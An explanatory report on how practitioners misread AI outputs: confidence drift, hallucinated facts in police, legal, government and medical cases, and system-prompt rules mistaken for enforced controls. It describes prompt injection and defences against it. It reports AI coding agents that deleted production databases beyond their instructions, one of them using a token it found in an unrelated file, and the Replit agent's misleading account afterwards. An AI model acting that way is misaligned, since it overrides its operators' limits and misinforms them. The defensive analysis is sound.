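Cummaudo and colleagues sent the same images to the three labelling services about every eight days, in two periods between April 2018 and March 2019. Service A changed its top label for 16.19% of the 1,650 images in one collection and 5.85% of the 5,000 in another. When the top label stayed the same, the confidence scores barely changed.

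A change as small as capitalization can disable a product that relies on a classifier's labels. During the study, services A and C changed the capitalization of their labels. If a fire alarm's code checks for exactly "Fire", it will ignore "fire", however high the confidence score. The vendors did not tell developers about such changes, and Cummaudo and colleagues advised against using these services in safety-critical systems.

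Chen and colleagues found larger changes in confidence. One of their collections of spoken digits contains 2,000 recordings of speakers with American, French and German accents. Between 2020 and 2021, the accuracy of Microsoft's service on this collection fell from 82.7% to 81.1%, but its average confidence rose by 31.7 percentage points on the recordings for which it gave the same answer in both years. Its accuracy on those recordings was unchanged, so its confidence scores for them can't have been calibrated in both years.

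Suppose a company has a person check every answer with a confidence below 0.9. A recording that scored 0.65 in 2020 would have gone to a reviewer. With a typical increase, it would score about 0.97 in 2021, and the same answer, right or wrong, would go unchecked. A fall in confidence would instead send reviewers answers they didn't need to check.

A service can also change many of its answers while its overall accuracy changes little. IBM's accuracy on the same 2,000 recordings rose from 74.7% to 78.0% between 2020 and 2021, a net gain of about 66 correct answers, but about 412 answers changed. A customer who depended on answers that went from right to wrong could have been worse off.

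Across the whole study, performance shifted in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset, but services that read emotions from faces barely changed. The measurements end in 2022, so a developer can't use them to judge how quickly a particular service changes now.

Cummaudo and colleagues recommend that developers keep a set of images typical of their product and send it to the service regularly. Even a small set can reveal a broad change. If 5.85% of top labels change, a random sample of 50 images has about a 95% chance of including at least one whose label changed. To check whether the threshold still works, the team also needs the correct label for each image and enough images with scores near the threshold to see which ones have crossed it.

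## Generated text read as a record or a measurement

A generative model can write anything, including a quotation nobody said or a price that appears in no contract, whereas a classifier can only choose from its list of labels. Practitioners use generative models to search for facts, extract figures from documents, judge cases and transcribe speech. The output often looks just like a stored record or an instrument reading, and people who receive it may treat it as one.

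### How a model writes an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, picking each according to probabilities that depend on the question and on what it has already written.

Suppose a user asks when two football clubs last played each other, and the model has written "They last met in". For simplicity, assume each year is one token.

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 40% |
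| 2021 | 35% |
| 2016 | 15% |
| All others | 10% |

If the system always picks the most likely token, it outputs "2019" on every run, so asking again wouldn't reveal how close the alternatives were. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, it outputs "2019" in about four runs out of ten. Either way, the user sees only a year. The model then continues from that year and may add a matching score and stadium, which makes the answer look better researched.

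If two clubs have never met, a database of matches returns an empty result. A language model can generate "I don't know of any such match" only if those words are likely enough to be selected. Once the text reads "They last met in", they are no longer likely enough.

Long quotations are fragile for a related reason. If each token has a 98% chance of matching the original, and the chances are independent, a quotation of 50 tokens is entirely correct with probability

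0.98^50 ≈ 36%

A model is much more likely to get each token of a quotation right if the quotation is famous or the model can copy it from its prompt. But a reader can't tell a quotation with one wrong word from an exact one without checking the original.

A number written by a language model can't normally be traced to a database row, and its error rate is unknown until somebody tests the model on that task. A number in a database may be wrong too, but somebody entered it, and an auditor can find the row. A classifier's label has no source row either, but a team can measure how often the labels are wrong and expect a similar error rate on similar inputs. Some products give the language model's number a source by letting the model query a database, though the model still writes the query and copies out the result.

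### A search that returned a football match

A chatbot writes new text, even when it has searched the web first, but people who use it as a search engine may expect its answer to exist somewhere on the web. A search engine links to pages that people can inspect, even if those pages are full of mistakes.

On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group, which advises Birmingham City Council on public events, decided that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should get no tickets for their team's match at Aston Villa. The decision drew heavy criticism, so the group met again on 24 October to reconsider it. West Midlands Police gave the group a written report stating that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

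There was no such match. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a report by the head of the police inspectorate, traced the error to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that someone in the force had used for a search. One interviewee called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for false content that a model presents as fact. The sentence named two real clubs, a competition and an exact date, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt it from its form. Copilot might have found a misleading page or written something that no page supported, and only a record of the search could show which.

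The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) recounts that Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, wrongly told MPs that the match came from "social media scraping" and later that it came from a Google search. He also told them that his force did not use AI. He then wrote to correct this. The committee accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot, which the force had not authorised for this work, but criticised him for not finding out.

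The best-documented mistaken belief in this case is therefore Guildford's belief about where the sentence came from. Once someone pastes a chatbot's answer into a report, it looks like any other sentence. It is less clear what the person who ran the search expected from Copilot. In August 2026, the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), was still investigating an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.

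The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because the police first presented it eight days later. However, the Home Affairs Committee found that a police letter of 10 October had already included questionable claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the police's assessment of the fans. He also found that some material in the later report had bypassed the force's intelligence unit. A team is unlikely to check a false search result that supports what it already thinks, however much it knows about language models.

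The force suspended its use of Copilot, and the suspension was still in place in March 2026, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026).

### Answers written from retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation is meant to reduce this kind of error by searching for documents and adding them to the model's prompt. If a lawyer asks when a court decided an obscure case, the model can then copy the year from the case record, whereas without retrieval it may generate a year that is merely plausible.

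A product that generates answers from a set of documents can still state things those documents don't contain. It is easy to assume otherwise, and sellers of legal research tools encouraged this mistake. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext told lawyers that its assistant did not make up facts.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three such tools and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without any documents.

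| Tool | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% of answers were accurate, the highest share of the three |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% were accurate, and it hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two |
| Ask Practical Law AI | More than 60% were incomplete, meaning it declined to answer or cited nothing for its key claims |

Some errors began with the search. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real opinion by another judge. They suspect that the embeddings of the query and the case were close because the text repeated the word "judge" and one party was called Luther. Embedding searches return the nearest document, and the model wrote its answer as though that document were the right one.

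Other errors arose when the tools generated their answers. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with a legal test that the Supreme Court had overturned. It linked to a real case that was still valid but described the old test. A lawyer who clicked the link would have to read the case closely and know the later law to notice the problem.

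Part of the misunderstanding came from the word "hallucination". LexisNexis used it narrowly, in effect promising that its links led to real documents, but a customer could reasonably take "hallucination-free" to mean that the answers were true.

With 202 questions, a measured rate of 17% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The test also included questions with false premises and questions about areas where the law varies or has changed, so a lawyer with simpler questions might see fewer errors. The results may also be out of date, because LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4, which Westlaw's tool appeared to use, with several generations of stronger models.

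Those newer models should follow their documents more faithfully, but the 2024 test can't show by how much. A better model also doesn't help if the search retrieves the wrong case. A law firm can measure the current error rate by checking a random sample of answers against their cited sources. If it finds no errors in 300 answers, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, by the same 3/n rule that applies to a detector's false alarms.

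### Contract values that the model misread

A model that extracts facts from a document still generates each value, so it can pick the wrong number or write a value for a field that the document leaves out. A team may nevertheless treat the results as a database, because extraction seems safer than answering from memory when the right answer should be on the page.

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting body, to help find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. He had no experience in government or health care, and he finished the first version of his tool on his second day. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and reported that the tool had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

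The tool used a language model twice for each contract. The first pass extracted details such as the contract number and total value, and the second decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. Both passes received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or about 2,500 words. ProPublica analyzed the prompts and traced some wrong values to outdated versions of contracts and others to unrelated numbers on the page. The correct values were available in a public database, so the tool didn't need a language model to find them.

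A simple check would have exposed the problem. If 1,100 contracts were worth $34 million each, they would total $37.4 billion. Sorting the column would also have shown the same figure repeatedly, which would rarely happen in a database of real contracts.

The prompt for the second pass called for a verdict, so the model gave one even when the first pass had extracted no information. For one contract, the first pass returned "not found" for every field. The model then treated the contract as one for administrative services and labelled it "munchable", one of the verdicts the prompt allowed. The contract actually covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients.

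Lavingia doesn't seem to have mistaken the output for a reliable record. He told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He blamed a lack of time and the old models available at the VA. He also said VA staff had later corrected the wrong values and people reviewed every contract before cancelling it. The reporters found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on his list, but they couldn't establish how much the tool had influenced those decisions. The greater danger may have been that people who received the list would trust it, since they saw contracts marked munchable at the top without necessarily knowing how little of each document the model had processed.

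### A yes or no from a chatbot

A language model that answers "yes" or "no" looks like a classifier with two categories and can do the same job. A team can measure its error rate as it would a classifier's, by comparing its answers with examples people have labelled. Without that test, the team doesn't know how often a "yes" is right, or even whether the model applies the category as the team defines it. When O'Brien and colleagues checked the chatbot conversations that their language models had picked out as misunderstandings, about 40% did not meet the researchers' definition.

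Two other DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, reviewed grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency that funds scholarship. The agency's staff had already rated each grant for its connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Fox put the short descriptions of grants that the staff had marked "not applicable" into ChatGPT. According to the court's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to begin with "Yes." or "No.", add a brief explanation, and keep the whole answer under 120 characters. According to Fortune (2026), he also told it not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description".

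Fox did not define DEI in the prompt, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a project to recover ancient texts attributed to Moses, on the grounds that the texts would give insight into Jewish thought. It also answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes, with an explanation that described the industry's lobbying and ended with "#DEI".

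The prompt's wording made such answers likely. It asked whether a project related to diversity "at all", which is true in some way of almost any study of people, and it gave no way to answer "unclear". The model also had to write "Yes." or "No." before the explanation, so the visible explanation could not have shaped the verdict. The model generated the explanation as a continuation of text that already contained the verdict, and for the plastics project that explanation had no apparent link to DEI.

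Judge McMahon suggested another cause, which was that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that the user wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. Nobody appears to have tested this, though it would be easy. A researcher could run the same descriptions again, ask whether each project was unrelated to DEI, and count how many verdicts changed.

Fox was working through grants that the agency's staff had marked "not applicable", so every "Yes" from ChatGPT contradicted a human rating. The staff could have been wrong, but a sensible response to the disagreement would have been to read the application. Fox and Cavanaugh read none of the applications. Fox added ChatGPT's answers to the lists of grants for termination. The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the lists without being told how the explanations had been written. He later testified that some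 explanations made no sense.

In April 2025 DOGE terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. McMahon ruled that the terminations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* notes that the government could not shift responsibility to the software, which McMahon called its "chosen instrument".

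Misplaced faith in ChatGPT's verdicts probably didn't cause most of these terminations. Fox testified that he was looking for more grants to terminate, and he had already sorted some into a list called "Craziest Grants" by searching for words such as "tribal" and "melting pot". DOGE spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years, so a "No" can't have protected many. The verdicts mainly made it look as if a review had led to decisions that DOGE was already inclined to make, which could mislead anyone who later read the spreadsheet.

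### Transcripts with words nobody spoke

People who have used dictation software expect it to confuse words that sound alike, so they check for errors such as "fifteen" for "fifty". A generative transcriber can also add whole sentences, which are harder to spot because they read smoothly.

Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, generates each token based on the recording and the words it has already written. When the recording is clear, the sound largely determines the next word. During a pause or a burst of noise, the recording contains little information about the next word, but the earlier words still make some continuations more likely. The model may then write a sentence that fits the conversation but nobody said.

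Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, studied the harm that Whisper's invented passages could do. According to Fortune (2024), Koenecke found that nearly 40% of the invented passages (not of all transcripts) were harmful or concerning because they could misrepresent the speaker. Other researchers and engineers had seen Whisper add racial commentary, violent language and nonexistent medical treatments.

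Hospitals were already using Whisper through a tool built by Nabla, a company that sells software for writing up medical appointments. Nabla had adapted the tool to medical language. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems used Nabla's software, according to Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*. The company estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million visits.

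Nabla's tool also erased the original recording, for what the company called "data safety reasons", as ABC News' *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* reports. Deleting the recording protects the patient's privacy and would do little harm if the transcript were an exact copy. But as William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, said, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." If the transcript contains an invented drug, the only remaining check is the memory of the people who were in the room.

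If even one transcript in a thousand contained an invented passage, a rate chosen only for illustration, seven million visits would produce 7,000 such transcripts. A doctor who reads the notes straight after the appointment may catch many of the errors. Nabla said it knew Whisper could hallucinate and was addressing the problem.

These reports date from October 2024 and describe the software of that time. A clinic choosing a transcriber now should test the current version on its own recordings, including some with long pauses, background noise and strong accents. It should also ask how long the vendor keeps the audio.

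### Asking the model how sure it is

One possible safeguard is to have the model state its confidence in each answer and send the doubtful ones to a person. Meyer and colleagues found that right answers to trivia questions tend to come with higher stated confidence than wrong ones, but a model can rank its answers well and still be badly overconfident.

Suppose a model extracts the values of 100 contracts. Its stated confidence is 99% for each of the 80 values that are right and 95% for each of the 20 that are wrong. These scores rank every right value above every wrong one, but their average is 98.2%, while the model's accuracy is 80%. A team that reviews only values with stated confidence below 90% would review none and accept all 20 errors.

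A threshold of 97% would catch every error in this example, but the team could find that threshold only by checking a sample of answers first. It might also stop working if the request were reworded, because the shifts that Meyer and colleagues saw after rewording would be enough to raise the figure on the wrong answers from 95% to 99%.

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal errors, because if the answers conflict, at least some of them must be wrong. But answers that agree may all be wrong for the same reason. For example, a model that reads an outdated version of a contract will probably return the same outdated value every time.

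For yes-or-no questions, some services let developers see the probability that the model assigned to the "Yes" token. A team can calibrate this number against labelled examples, as it would a classifier's confidence score. The calibrated number is a useful measurement for that prompt and model version, but the team needs to recalibrate if either changes.

### One model for every task

An integrator could now replace all three components at Mr Novak's door with a single generative model, and ask it in one request whether the man matches the portrait, what he is carrying and what he appears to be doing. This is simpler to build, and a strong model may do each task well. But the three answers come in one piece of text, and each can be wrong in a different way.

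| Task | Errors to count | What to compare the answers with |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Strangers accepted and tenants refused | Pairs of photos from the doorway camera in which the team knows who is who |
| Classification | Objects missed and objects wrongly reported | Photos that people have labelled, with harmless scenes about as common as at the real door |
| Interpretation | Statements that the picture does not support | The picture itself, checked by a person |

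A single accuracy figure for the whole product would hide these differences. A model that describes umbrellas perfectly may still confuse Mr Novak with his brother. A guard who sees that the model is right about the umbrella may also trust the match more than is warranted.

Errors can also spread from one answer to the next. After the model writes "This is Mr Novak", it generates the rest of its response partly from those words, so it may describe a tenant coming home when the picture shows a stranger trying the handle. With separate components, the classifier doesn't receive the matcher's output. An integrator can get some of the same protection by asking the three questions in separate requests, so that no answer becomes part of the prompt for another.

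The photograph may contain writing that the model treats as an instruction, while a conventional face matcher would ignore the writing. An update to the model also changes how it performs all three tasks. It might describe scenes better but accept more strangers, so the integrator needs to repeat all three tests before letting the new version control the lock.

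## Written instructions treated as enforced rules

A help desk that lets a language model issue refunds might put "Never refund more than $50 without a manager's approval" in the system prompt. This instruction makes larger unapproved refunds less likely but doesn't prevent them. Because it looks like a setting in payment software, a developer may expect it to be just as reliable.

### One sequence of tokens

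Suppose a customer asks for a $400 refund and attaches a letter. The application joins the system prompt, the customer's message and the letter into one text, with markers showing where each part begins. The model receives this text as a sequence of tokens and uses the whole sequence to compute the probabilities of the next token. If the model writes a request to use the refund tool, the application carries it out.

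The line about managers makes a $400 refund less likely. Developers also train models to prioritize system prompts over other text, which makes the refund even less likely. But an unusual case, or a sentence in the letter that resembles an instruction, can make it more likely again, and nothing outside the model compares the amount with $50.

Suppose the model breaks the rule in one of every 1,000 such conversations. A team that tries 50 conversations before launch has a 95% chance of seeing no violation, and may conclude that the rule works. Over 1,000 conversations, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

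That calculation assumes violations happen at random. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text into the model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. The attacker can keep looking for wording that works, so a low average failure rate offers little protection.

### A check in ordinary code

The help desk could instead put the rule in the program that issues refunds:

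if amount > 50 and not manager_approved: refuse

This line runs every time the model requests a refund, and it blocks any refund above $50 that a manager hasn't approved, whatever the model has written. But if the model itself fills in "manager_approved", the check is no stronger than the prompt. The value has to come from somewhere the model can't change, such as the manager's own login.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) compared written instructions alone with written instructions backed by code checks, using simulated assistants for airline bookings, cars and medical records. Every assistant had the full set of rules in its system prompt. The researchers counted the runs in which an assistant broke at least one rule that code could check, then added the checks and reran the tasks.

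| Assistant and model | Runs that broke a rule, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users tried to make the medical assistant break a rule, it did so in 62% of runs. With the checks in place, violations fell to zero in every test because the code rejected every request that broke a rule. The checks didn't stop the assistants from completing tasks. When the code rejected a request, it returned an error message explaining the problem, and the model could then try something else. The airline assistant's small gains could be due to chance.

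Models newer than GPT-5 would probably break fewer rules. The count also includes runs where the assistant acted without the information needed to check a rule, so some of the counted violations might have harmed nobody.

Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules they examined, usually with a simple comparison, such as checking whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Other rules need judgment. One barred the airline assistant from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it, and a program can't easily determine what counts as asking.

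### Why prompt injection is not like SQL injection

Web developers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a well-understood attack on databases. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous.

SQL is a language for sending commands to databases. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types:

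SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE name = 'Novak'

Entering the name O'Neill breaks this program because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and parses the remaining letters as part of the command. An attacker can exploit the same flaw to run their own commands.

The standard remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the name separately:

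SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE name = ?

The database works out the command's structure before it uses the name, so the name can't change that structure. O'Neill finds her booking, and the database treats an attacker's text as a name that matches no booking.

A language model has no such placeholder. Inside the model, David C writes, there is "only ever 'next token'". The markers around the customer's letter are tokens too, and training makes the model more likely to treat the text between them as data but doesn't guarantee it.

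That phrase resembles the "just autocomplete" theory, which Lin criticised for ignoring what later training can do. A model that predicts tokens could learn to ignore almost every instruction in a document, but nobody could guarantee how it would behave on text it had never seen. A parameterised query, by contrast, works for any name. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

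The comparison is harmful because it implies that a complete fix exists. A developer who believes this may install a filter, consider the problem solved, and give the model access to payments and customer records. David C has noticed this misunderstanding among security professionals with web application experience, though the evidence comes from conversations, not a survey.

### An "inherently confusable deputy"

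David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, a backup service with access to every file might copy a private one for a user who has no right to see it. The developer can fix this by making the service check the user's rights first. David C considers language models "inherently confusable" because no fix can entirely prevent this kind of misuse. Developers should therefore assume that a prompt injection will sometimes succeed and limit the damage it can do.

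For the help desk, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the refund tool. If the tool can send any amount to any card, an attacker could empty the company's account. If it refunds at most $50 per order, and only to the card that paid, a successful injection costs the company little and can't send money to a stranger's card.

David C also recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of an outside party whenever it processes that party's text, a rule that came out of an online discussion. After reading a customer's letter, the assistant could do only what the customer could do on the website. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong component for the job.

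### Partial defences

Developers can still make injection harder. They can train models to give the operator's instructions priority, mark outside text as data, or use a detector for suspicious content. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking the data made attacks less likely to succeed, but warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword them endlessly.

Suppose one of these defences cuts an attack's success rate from 10% to 1%. For a malicious document that arrives once, this is a large improvement. But an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Partial defences are therefore more useful when somebody monitors the logs, since dozens of failed attempts may appear there before one succeeds.

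In 2026 these defences were still justified as ways to reduce risk. Hong and colleagues argue that safety training and detectors built on language models both lower it, but that neither can rule out a particular action. Better models help, as the drop from 52% to 20% between GPT-4o and GPT-5 shows, but that test mainly measured ordinary rule-breaking, not resistance to skilled attackers.

In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a design that comes closer to a parameterised query. A model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and ordinary code carries it out. Text from documents can supply values for the plan, such as an invoice total, but can't add steps. A dishonest invoice could still state the wrong total. The design is also less suited to tasks where the assistant has to read a letter to find out what the customer wants, because it can't plan everything in advance.

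### What agent developers counted as security

In *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 independent developers in China who had built AI agents, products in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. The developers worked alone or in small teams, and only one had a background in security or privacy.

When the interviewers asked about security and privacy risks, the developers talked mostly about harm that users would notice, such as wrong answers in a lesson or unsafe content in a children's product. Only one brought up prompt injection without being asked about it, and compared it to attacks on databases. Eight recognised that people could use specially written input to manipulate an agent or extract its prompt or private documents. One of them had seen a viewer's comment make an animated presenter meow. Eleven were unaware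 of certain other attacks on models even when the interviewers named them.

Bieringer and colleagues found that practitioners pictured attacks on models as ordinary break-ins, whereas many of the agent developers did not picture an attacker at all. Failing to mention an attack doesn't prove ignorance of it, though, and another developer had learned at a previous company how to counter prompt injection.

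Zhang and colleagues consider it a mistake to count hallucination as a security risk. The distinction between hallucinations and security risks matters less once an agent can act, because an agent that invents an account number can send money to the wrong person without any attacker involved. A developer who thinks only about accidents risks testing the agent only with honest users.

Thirteen developers made their own safeguards, including fine-tuned models, tools for removing names and custom encryption code. One wrote a program to detect passwords and rental details in users' messages. These measures can protect stored data, but most don't limit what an agent does with its tools.

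Ten developers had restricted their agents to fixed workflows, usually because they were worried about hallucination. This also limits the damage from prompt injection, since the agent can take only the steps in the workflow. Like some of Bieringer's participants, they had adopted one of the more effective defences for a different reason. Six others omitted checks on their own servers because they assumed that reputable services were secure by default.

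The participants were volunteers, mostly recruited through the social apps Rednote and WeChat, and some lacked the time or money to do more. The numbers apply to this group, not to agent developers in general.

### What deployed system prompts contain

Established companies also put many of their rules in writing. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 mostly leaked system prompts from 62 vendors. About 58% of the words concerned tools and procedures, 5.4% safety policy, and 0.2% the boundary between trusted instructions and other text.

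The researchers also examined 4,725 lines with emphatic wording such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL". Of these, 639 concerned tool use, 478 concerned safely editing files and code, and only 56 concerned harmful content. Vendors therefore put much of their emphasis on actions that code could often restrict. Readers can't tell from the prompts whether code also restricts them. A line forbidding deletion may be the only protection, or the system may reject deletion requests anyway and the line just keeps the model from making them.

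Prompts from 35 of the 62 vendors contained at least one defence against injection, but most of these only told the model to keep its prompt secret, as the developer who wrote the "very light threat" did. Secrecy doesn't stop a model from following a stranger's instructions, and most of these prompts had leaked anyway. Only seven vendors combined three or more defences, such as marking outside text as data and telling the model to ignore instructions inside it.

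These figures are rough. Nobody has verified most of the leaked copies, and the program that sorted the text put only 35 of 48 sampled passages in the right category. A collection of leaks may also over-represent products with poorly protected prompts.

A published system prompt can omit much of the full text. The versions Anthropic published for five Claude models averaged about 3,100 words, and roughly 35% of that text concerned safety. The leaked versions averaged about 20,200 words, and only 9% of that text concerned safety, because they included long instructions for using tools. An integrator who read only the published text would miss most of what the model is told about taking actions. Even the complete text would not show how the product behaves. For this reason, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, warn against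 using system prompts as the main evidence of safety.

### A code freeze without a lock

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. During what he called a "code and action freeze", the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

A software team can enforce a code freeze by making its systems reject changes. Lemkin's freeze seems to have been only an instruction. According to CPO Magazine, he said he had told the agent to freeze the code at least a dozen times, which would have been unnecessary if his systems had blocked changes. The agent was working on development but could still change the production database, which held the live data.

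Lemkin asked how anyone could use the tool in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". His question suggests he had expected his orders to be binding, although he may already have had doubts, since he repeated the instructions.

Replit's main remedy was a technical limit. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones "to prevent this categorically", as SFist (2025) reports. An agent with no connection to the production database can't delete it, however badly it follows instructions. Replit also began work on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat.

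After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. The agent also said it had "panicked", but that explanation was generated text, not a log of what caused the deletion. Lemkin later said he should have challenged what the agent told him about the database.

### A token with too much access

On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a test environment when it encountered a problem with login details. It found an access token, which works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted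 the database. The deletion took nine seconds and also made the backups unavailable.

One developer in the study by Zhang and colleagues had worried about almost exactly this. The developer kept database credentials in local configuration files and thought an agent might find and use them if it couldn't finish a task by normal means.

Crane says the agent broke both Cursor's built-in rules and his own project's rules. But the rule the agent quoted afterwards prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't strictly cover it, though a sensible employee would have understood the intention. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

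The missing safeguard was a limit on the token, which Crane had created to manage web domains. He says he didn't know that it could delete data. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens were available but admits that the process didn't make the choice obvious.

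Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, but they are limited by workspace, project or environment, not by operation. A token limited to the test environment should have prevented the deletion. But a token created to manage the production website's domains might still have been able to delete production data.

Railway recovered the database and changed its system so that customers can undo such deletions for 48 hours. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's official connection for agents, which offers a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That is true only if the agent has no other way to send commands to Railway. The PocketOS agent sent its command directly, using a token it had found on the computer. A safer connection would not have removed that token.

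Crane's mistaken belief in written instructions was only part of the problem. He was also wrong about what an ordinary access token could do, and a faulty script with the same token could have deleted the same data.

An instruction can also fail when an agent is mistaken about where it is working. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. A rule against changing production data would not have helped, because an agent trying to obey it could have made the same mistake. If the agent had only had the password for the test database, the production database would have rejected its command.

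## How far mistaken beliefs explain unsafe deployments

A mistaken belief held before an accident does not necessarily explain it. After losing the PocketOS database, Crane said he hadn't known that his access token could delete data. But a busy founder who knew this might still have left the token in the same file, meaning to replace it later.

### What would show that a belief was the cause

A convincing case that a mistaken belief led to an unsafe deployment needs three pieces of evidence. The first is a record of the belief from before the harm, since people may explain their decisions differently afterwards, especially if they face a lawsuit. The second is a design choice that follows from the belief. The third is evidence that the practitioner, given the same budget and deadline, chooses better once somebody corrects the belief.

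Before the integrator sets the threshold for Mr Novak's door, a researcher could ask her what a score of 0.93 means. Suppose she says it means a 93% chance of a match, and sets the lock to open at 0.90. The researcher then explains similarity scores and lets her choose again. Her belief mattered if she now tests the threshold on pictures from the doorway camera, but it made little difference if she leaves the threshold alone because the launch is on Monday.

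In *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) recorded practitioners' beliefs and the choices that followed. They interviewed 17 people, mostly at startups and other small organisations. Five relied on human judgment to catch a model's mistakes, and at least two of the five thought users needed no extra tools to do this. Earlier research had found that people tend to defer to a model even when they would do better alone. But nobody told the interviewees about this finding and then observed what they built next.

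Better-known cases also fall short of the full test:

| Case | Belief recorded beforehand | Choice that follows from it | Better choice after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon's arrest | Partly: the officer noted the 93% but not what he took it to mean | The warrant application repeated the figure | Not tested |
| The fire alarm Phoenix | No | The program labels whole photos | The developers confirmed the bug, which doesn't show what they would choose next time |
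| The PocketOS token | No, Crane described it afterwards | He stored a token that could delete data | Not tested |

Without the third piece of evidence, it is easy to overestimate how many unsafe deployments mistaken beliefs cause. Suppose 60 of 100 teams misunderstand similarity scores, and 30 of those 60 choose an unsafe threshold. Of the 40 teams that understand the scores, 12 (30%) also choose an unsafe one, perhaps because they are in a hurry. Then 30 of the 42 unsafe deployments, or 71%, come from teams with the mistaken belief. But if correcting the belief lowered those teams' rate to 30%, 18 of the 60 would still choose an unsafe threshold. The correction would prevent 12 of the 42 unsafe deployments, or 29%.

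Even that estimate assumes the two groups differ only in what they believe. Teams that understand the scores may also have more money and more time to test. For a fair comparison, researchers would correct the mistaken belief among a randomly chosen half of the teams.

### Time and money

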